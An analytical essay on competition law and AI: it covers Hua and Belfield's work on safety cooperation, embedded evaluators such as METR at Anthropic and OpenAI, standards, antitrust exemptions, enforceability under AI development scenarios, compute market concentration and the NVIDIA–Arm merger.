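An auditor that passes secrets between competitors gives them no legal protection, and can itself be liable. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, helped producers of organic peroxides run a cartel. It kept their agreements in its safe and calculated how far they had strayed from their quotas. In 2008 the EU's Court of First Instance upheld a finding that it had broken competition law, even though it sold no peroxides itself. If an audit brings a significant competitive advantage, every developer must also be able to seek one on the same objective terms.

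Hua and Belfield repeatedly suggest the Partnership on AI as the auditor, and at one point suggest that it could send its own staff into laboratories and publish a periodic "trust report". The Partnership is a doubtful choice by their own reasoning, because member companies sit on its executive committee and it is probably an undertaking itself. A research institute outside the AI market, which they also mention, would be easier to defend.

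AI companies adopted a similar arrangement in 2026, though apparently for other reasons. In a September essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed embedding evaluators and cited bank supervision as the precedent (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun to receive access like that of employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six staff had company equipment and workspace. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto what METR publishes.

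A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four embedded assessors, with Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. METR therefore handles the secrets of two direct competitors. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed", which limit who knows what. This is the kind of safeguard the 2021 article calls for. These limits would work best if different people assessed each company, because an assessor cannot forget one developer's training run when examining another's.

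METR's first major report under Anthropic's new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid accelerating other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on missing material. This satisfies the rule against passing on secrets, but readers have to take much of the report on trust.

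A UK House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the full text. White (2026), the head of Anthropic's UK and Irish business, refused on 4 December, saying the removed material was highly commercially sensitive but accepting that its removal made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that Anthropic could share the text in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. White did not mention competition law, and it does not seem to be the obstacle. The committee is not a competitor, so giving it a confidential copy would not be an exchange between rivals unless the committee passed the material on.

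OpenAI allows its assessors less access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside the company for four months with limited access, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers said the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but praises the choice of assessors. Narrow access reduces the competition risk because assessors have less information to pass on, but it also limits what they can find.

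METR's independence is more contested. Gyges argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be an effective check, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges is concerned that METR will be too lenient. The closeness also matters for competition law, because people who are friends or share offices can pass on secrets. Equal access to evaluators is also unsettled. If customers or governments came to expect an embedded METR team, smaller developers might be at a disadvantage unless METR or a comparable evaluator would take them on.

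An auditor that reports on one company's safety practices raises few concerns. But Amodei called embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments", meaning promises to limit the speed of development. The legal risk would be greatest if several developers agreed to slow down and METR checked their compliance. Its work would then resemble AC-Treuhand's calculations, and its legal position would depend on whether the slowdown itself was lawful.

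### Standards and publication norms

Standards interest AI safety researchers because they let outsiders compare developers' claims. A benchmark measures how well a system performs on a set task, and an audit trail records the steps in its operation and perhaps its design and testing. A standard could also cover secure enclaves, which are protected environments where software can run without interference. An AI developer and a chip maker can usually work on enclaves together without difficulty, because their products complement each other. If AI developers then agree among themselves how to use enclaves, they are setting a standard between competitors.

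A standard that does not risk creating market power generally falls outside Article 101(1). One that does can still fall outside it if four conditions are met:

- Members remain free to develop other standards and products that do not comply.
- All competitors in the affected markets can take part fairly in choosing the standard.
- The procedure is open and transparent, with objective and non-discriminatory voting rights.
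- Everyone can use the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

The relevant markets may include the AI product, the technology the standard calls for, standard-setting itself, and testing or certification. For example, a standard for audit trails that required one company's software could exclude other suppliers whose software worked just as well.

Hua and Belfield apply the conditions to the Partnership on AI as it worked in 2020. Its members were important enough that even a voluntary standard would probably have a large effect. It did well on most conditions, because members could ignore its standards, the public could comment on drafts, and it published the results online. Its procedure was weaker, with no formal vote and no way for outsiders to tell how it took their comments into account. Hua and Belfield advised the Partnership to publish a clear procedure, and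 contrasted it with the engineering body IEEE, which has formal voting and a right of appeal. The criticism was fair. However, a footnote introducing the Partnership still contains a drafting placeholder, "founded in 201X", so the details are worth checking before relying on them.

Publication norms that offer guidance, such as a guide to assessing one's own research or a pool of experts to consult, would usually be lawful if they were voluntary and competed with other guidance. Prohibitions carry more risk. An agreement to withhold dangerous research could be a restriction of output by object, and so may a rule against publishing without the Partnership's approval. A journal that sets its own policy probably falls outside Article 101 because it is acting alone.

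The authors also worry that established companies could use such a prohibition against newcomers, because the definition of dangerous research is debatable. They suggest less restrictive alternatives, such as removing the most dangerous details or publishing only to a trusted group. But if that group consists of competing laboratories, they will be exchanging non-public research, so the information test applies again.

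### Should the law protect safety cooperation?

Felstead cites Anthropic's request for antitrust clarity in calling for reform. Felstead would build on American laws including the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which also reduces the damages companies may owe over joint research. If their project qualifies, they may owe only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. For example, if a joint safety test unlawfully caused a competitor $100 million of harm, the companies could owe $100 million instead of $300 million.

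The Act's definition of a joint venture includes theoretical analysis, prototype testing and the exchange of research information, so it could cover much red-teaming and work on benchmarks. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, argues for joint research before products reach the market on the grounds that discoveries benefit people who never paid for them, which leaves companies with too little incentive to make them alone. That reasoning applies well to safety research, but the Act's exclusion of output limits would still apply if a warning between companies led them to agree on a delay.

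Felstead also proposes an exemption modelled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from antitrust liability when they exchange information about cyber threats. Such an exemption would suit incident sharing. Some of this sharing already happens through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A warning about a new way to trick chatbots reveals little about a developer's plans, much less than a warning that an unreleased model has gained a dangerous capability. If membership brought a material commercial advantage, the EU test would also require the Forum to admit members on fair terms.

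Opponents of exemptions fear that companies would use safety as a pretext for restricting competition. Bloomberg Law's *AI Antitrust Enforcement Supports Consumers, National Security* urges the American authorities to use their existing powers against collusion, arguing that reluctance to enforce the law has already encouraged anticompetitive conduct. The 2021 article partly supports this fear, warning that auditors could serve as a front for collusion and that norms could hinder new entrants. A broad exemption would also weaken the private lawsuits that might expose such abuse.

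Much of the cooperation that Hua and Belfield consider low-risk has gone ahead without an antitrust exemption. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes. This partly answers the worry that antitrust law limits testing to released models, at least when a third party does the testing. Companies may have a greater need for legal protection when they exchange information about unreleased models directly, but they could also abuse those exchanges most easily. A narrow exemption for specified threat information therefore looks easier to justify than a general one for safety cooperation.

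### Who has taken up the 2021 article

The article has circulated among people who work on AI governance. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, lists it as reading on how antitrust law may constrain safety cooperation. CSER's *Competition law levers* records that Belfield presented the fourteen forms at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in 2022. The listing and the talk are not evidence that a company or regulator used the work.

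Felstead also covers joint testing, incident sharing and standards, but does not cite the article. Felstead quotes EU guidance on combining complementary skills, which Hua and Belfield also used, so the similar conclusions could easily have come from the same legal materials. The embedded evaluators of 2026 also resemble the "trust report" proposal, but Amodei gave banking as the precedent.

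## Whether competition law can still be enforced as AI advances

The 2021 article is mostly advice to developers on how to cooperate without breaking competition law. In their later work, Hua and Belfield treat the law as a tool that regulators can use to shape how companies develop AI, and ask whether it will keep working as the technology improves. They set out their framework in a Verfassungsblog post of 18 August 2022. Their term "effective enforceability" means how well competition law achieves its aims in practice, and they divide it into four parts:

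- The conduct falls within the law's jurisdiction.
- The law has no loopholes, and courts apply it as legislators intended.
- Regulators have the independence, resources and expertise to detect a breach and win the case.
- The remedy repairs the harm.

A single weakness in enforcement, such as delay, can make competition law ineffective. Suppose a dominant cloud provider refuses capacity to a small AI developer to favour its own models. The Commission may have jurisdiction, a clear rule and good lawyers, but if the developer closes before the Commission wins the case, the remedy comes too late to help that developer.

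### Six variables

Hua and Belfield then take six features of AI development that could turn out differently, and ask how each would affect enforceability if everything else stayed the same.

Whether a developer is private or state-run mainly affects jurisdiction, and enforcement becomes harder the more the developer is or acts like a state. A private company that sells AI is almost certainly an undertaking, but a state laboratory may be able to claim sovereign immunity. Immunity does not cover commercial acts, so EU law could probably apply to a state laboratory that sold chatbot subscriptions, but not to one that designed weapons for its own army.

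More capable AI mostly makes enforcement harder too. A company with transformative AI could use it to hide a cartel or the extent of its own market power, for example through better communications or more complicated finances. Its wealth might provoke a public backlash and closer scrutiny. But if it grew rich less visibly, it might gain so much influence over regulators that they became unwilling to bring a case. The post omits the possibility that regulators could use advanced AI as well, for instance to search millions of company documents. The difficulty of enforcement would then depend partly on whether regulators or companies had better systems.

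Fast development also weakens enforcement. A new technology may cause harm that existing rules don't cover, and regulators may finish a case too late to help anyone.

Hua and Belfield think a collection of specialised AI services, an arrangement called Comprehensive AI Services, would be easier to police than a single agent pursuing goals. An inspector could monitor communication between the services, even without understanding what happens inside each one, and a regulator could turn a service into an independent company. A single agent would be harder to divide. Today's foundation models fit neither description well, because one model can support thousands of applications, as the pair note in their 2023 workshop paper. A regulator could separate the applications from the developer but could not usefully split the model itself. It might instead order the developer to license the model, since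 software is easy to copy.

Hua and Belfield think competition law would be harder to enforce with more AI developers, because market power is easier to prove against a clear leader. They also think enforcement would be easiest if computing power were the main limit on AI progress, and harder if data or talent were, because computing power is easier to measure and redistribute.

The analysis is qualitative and does not weight the variables. Even if each variable had only two settings, there would be 64 possible combinations, and many would include some factors that help enforcement and others that hinder it. For example, if a private company reached transformative AI quickly and alone, its private status and lack of equals would make it easier to police, but its power and speed would make it harder. The framework provides no way to determine which effects would be stronger. Hua and Belfield's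 conclusion that enforceability "remains strong in many scenarios" is therefore a judgement, though regulators could still usefully monitor the variables.

The post is based on a longer paper, *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under AI Development Scenarios* (2023), which appeared at a conference in 2024. The paper puts more emphasis on the economic and political power that a few AI companies already hold. The pair think generative AI could reinforce this power. The post mentions concentrated power mainly as a possible result of monopoly.

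### Slow cases and fast technology

A fine imposed years after a breach may not restore competition. The victims may have left the market, and the company may have earned enough in the meantime to make the breach worthwhile. In their 2021 article, Hua and Belfield say the Google Search investigation took eight years. The dates in their footnotes suggest about seven, from the first Google investigations in 2010 to the Shopping decision of 27 June 2017.

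AI capabilities change much faster than that. METR measures them by time horizon, which is the time skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes successfully half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they would grow about tenfold in a year and double almost 27 times in eight years, though eight years is much further than anyone can sensibly project the trend.

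METR's estimate of the doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR may have timed stronger people on the harder tasks, and this possible bias remains untested.

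But a time horizon measures what models can do, which is different from the market conditions a competition case examines. A company can stay dominant for a decade while its products change completely, so a late decision against it may still do some good. Fast progress is a bigger problem for the remedy. An order regulating how a company bundles a chatbot with its search engine may be useless if, by the time it takes effect, customers have agents search for them.

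*Achieving Monopoly Related to AI*, by the law firm Steptoe, argues that AI tools may work so quickly and on such a scale that authorities can hardly establish dominance in time. It describes the Digital Markets Act as the EU's response. The Act uses numerical thresholds to identify "gatekeepers", large platforms that must follow set rules, so the Commission does not first have to prove dominance in the traditional way.

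According to Hausfeld's *Regulating artificial intelligence*, the Commission held in 2024 that the Act could apply to AI in two ways. An AI provider could itself qualify as a gatekeeper by offering one of the services the Act covers, or an existing gatekeeper could build AI into such a service. Kirkwood (2025), in *Will the EU Designate AI Under the Digital Markets Act?*, listed the gatekeepers as Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta, Microsoft and Booking.com. OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA were not on the list, so the faster tool did not cover much of the industry that Hua and Belfield discuss.

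Fixed rules can also become outdated. ICLE, a research centre for law and economics, accepts that competition law may be slow but argues that its open-ended standards can adapt as markets change. This adaptability makes loopholes less of a worry than the post suggests, but it doesn't help a competitor that closes before the case ends.

### Whether a monopoly is easier to police

The claim about the number of developers is the least convincing of the six. Hua and Belfield argue that a regulator could more easily prove that a monopolist had market power, which is the first step in a case for abuse of dominance. Regulators might also review the monopolist's acquisitions more strictly. They then warn that a monopoly could concentrate control of technology, wealth and power, which might weaken enforcement.

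The warning undermines much of the claim. A monopoly would probably be easier to take to court, since proving market power helps a regulator to win, but the regulator must also stay independent of the company and find a remedy that works. Both would be harder if hospitals, tax offices and perhaps the regulator itself depended on one developer's systems. A government might hesitate to break up that developer, and the developer could probably afford any fine. Article 101, the subject of the 2021 paper, would have little use because a monopolist has no competitor to make an agreement with.

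Hua and Belfield also describe a market with three to five leading developers, but they do not say how enforceable competition law would be there. This is a significant gap because the AI frontier in 2026 looks more like that market than like a monopoly or a market of dozens. Collusion is also a serious worry in such a market, since a few companies can coordinate much more easily than a hundred can.

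### Why compute might be the best place to intervene

Belfield and Hua's other Verfassungsblog post, with Belfield as first author, is about compute, meaning the specialised chips, data centres and software used to train and run AI. They divide the supply chain into five steps: chip design, fabrication, assembly and testing, cloud computing, and the training of large models. They argue that a few companies control the important steps, that new companies can rarely enter, and that competition authorities have paid too little attention.

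In 2022, only the Dutch company ASML made the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto chips. Three companies could manufacture advanced chips, and only TSMC could make the most advanced ones. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron together supplied 93% of DRAM, a type of memory chip, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 61% of the cloud market. A new factory for advanced chips cost around $10 billion and took several years to build. These figures are now dated, but they explain why the authors expected market power to last.

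They also think compute is easier to regulate than talent or data. If a regulator ordered a company to transfer its best researchers to a competitor, the researchers could resign. A dataset's value depends on its quality, age and uniqueness, and on what the people in it have consented to. Privacy law may also prevent the company from handing it over. But chips are physical objects that an official can count. A regulator could split a cloud provider into two companies with similar data centres, or require a chip maker to supply its customers' competitors.

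Chips may be easy to count, but a regulator still has to decide which ones belong in the market. The post, for example, gives Intel 62% of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most used to train AI, with 20% for NVIDIA and 18% for AMD. These shares appear to include the basic graphics built into ordinary PC processors, which Intel sold in huge numbers but nobody used to train a large model. A regulator who relied on them would have investigated the wrong company. In the 2023 workshop paper, Belfield and Hua dropped the percentages and called NVIDIA the most important of the three suppliers.

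Competition law can also help new suppliers enter the market. EU state aid rules normally limit the subsidies that governments can give companies, but Belfield and Hua point out that the European Chips Act would let governments cover a chip factory's funding gap. If a factory cost €10 billion and investors expected it to earn back only €8 billion, a government could pay the missing €2 billion, provided the aid was necessary, appropriate and proportionate.

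### Nvidia and Arm

The main case study in the workshop paper is NVIDIA's abandoned $40 billion bid for Arm, a British company that licenses processor designs. Arm's designs had about 90% of the market for mobile processors, and some of its customers competed with NVIDIA. The Commission feared that the merged company would restrict those competitors' access to Arm's technology or give them a worse version.

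The Commission was also concerned about innovation. Arm's customers shared commercially sensitive information with it, and might stop doing so if NVIDIA, their competitor, owned Arm. NVIDIA might also direct Arm's research towards whatever was most profitable for itself, neglecting the needs of customers in other markets.

NVIDIA offered to keep Arm neutral. Regulators generally dislike such promises about future conduct, known as behavioural remedies, because somebody has to keep checking that the company complies. The Commission found the offer inadequate and opened an in-depth investigation. The American FTC and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) also opposed the deal, and NVIDIA abandoned it.

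Belfield and Hua conclude that one important regulator can stop a merger everywhere, because markets for compute are mostly global. If Japan had objected to a deal like this, the companies could hardly have left their Japanese business out of it. They also conclude that delay alone can stop a merger, because merger contracts often set a date after which either side may walk away.

Delay usually benefits a company under investigation for abuse, which keeps earning while the case continues, but it holds up a company that needs approval for a merger. Slow enforcement is therefore less of a problem for mergers than the six-variable framework implies. However, AI developers often obtain compute through partnerships instead of takeovers, and some of these partnerships may never come before a merger authority. The workshop paper mentions OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Google,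 and warns that developers' dependence on large technology companies could extend those companies' dominance into new markets.

The case is good evidence that regulators can stop a large deal in the compute supply chain, but not that they could divide an existing company's data centres or make NVIDIA share its chips fairly.

### Better algorithms

Belfield and Hua's case for compute also depends on a close link between computing power and performance. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That is less than ten times the 10²⁵ that Belfield and Hua gave for GPT-4 in 2023, although the newer models can do far more.

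Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Suppose a regulator split a company into two firms with identical data centres, but one kept the better research team and stayed a year ahead in algorithms. By that estimate, that firm could get as much from its chips as the other would from six times as many. To remove the advantage, the regulator would have to transfer knowledge or people, which Belfield and Hua consider much harder than dividing data centres.

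Kaplan also notes that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high. Outsiders evidently cannot measure compute well, though it is still easier to measure than talent because a regulator could demand the real figures. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A developer without chips would struggle both to train large models and to test new algorithms. Regulators therefore have good reason to protect access to compute, but a company's share of it is a poor guide to its power.

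### Whether regulators still neglect compute

The charge of neglect was only partly fair in 2022. Three authorities had already opposed the Arm merger, and Belfield and Hua themselves mentioned an FTC investigation of Amazon's cloud business. They made the charge more precise in 2023, when they welcomed regulators' recent interest in cloud computing but said that few people had studied chips, cloud services and AI models as one chain.

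Regulators have since paid much more attention to AI. In 2023 the CMA published an initial report on foundation models, which Cleary Gottlieb's *CMA Publishes Initial Report on AI Foundation Models* called a major development. The Commission issued a policy brief on generative AI in September 2024. Barnett's *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy* (2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint to Belfield and Hua's. It argues that American, EU and British regulators have opened investigations in a young market before anyone could identify significant harm.

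The legal paper *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* examines, under American law, how companies that dominate chips or cloud computing could extend their power into AI services. These companies might refuse to supply a competing developer, demand exclusivity, or sell computing power only together with their own AI. This analysis is close to the study of the whole chain that Belfield and Hua asked for.

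Their papers on enforcement and compute do not seem to have caused this change. The EA Forum copy of the enforceability post, which names Hua as first author, drew no comments. But the pair predicted in 2023 that regulators were highly likely to take more interest in the compute supply chain. The Commission, the FTC and the CMA had already shown in the Arm case that they were willing to act on such an interest.
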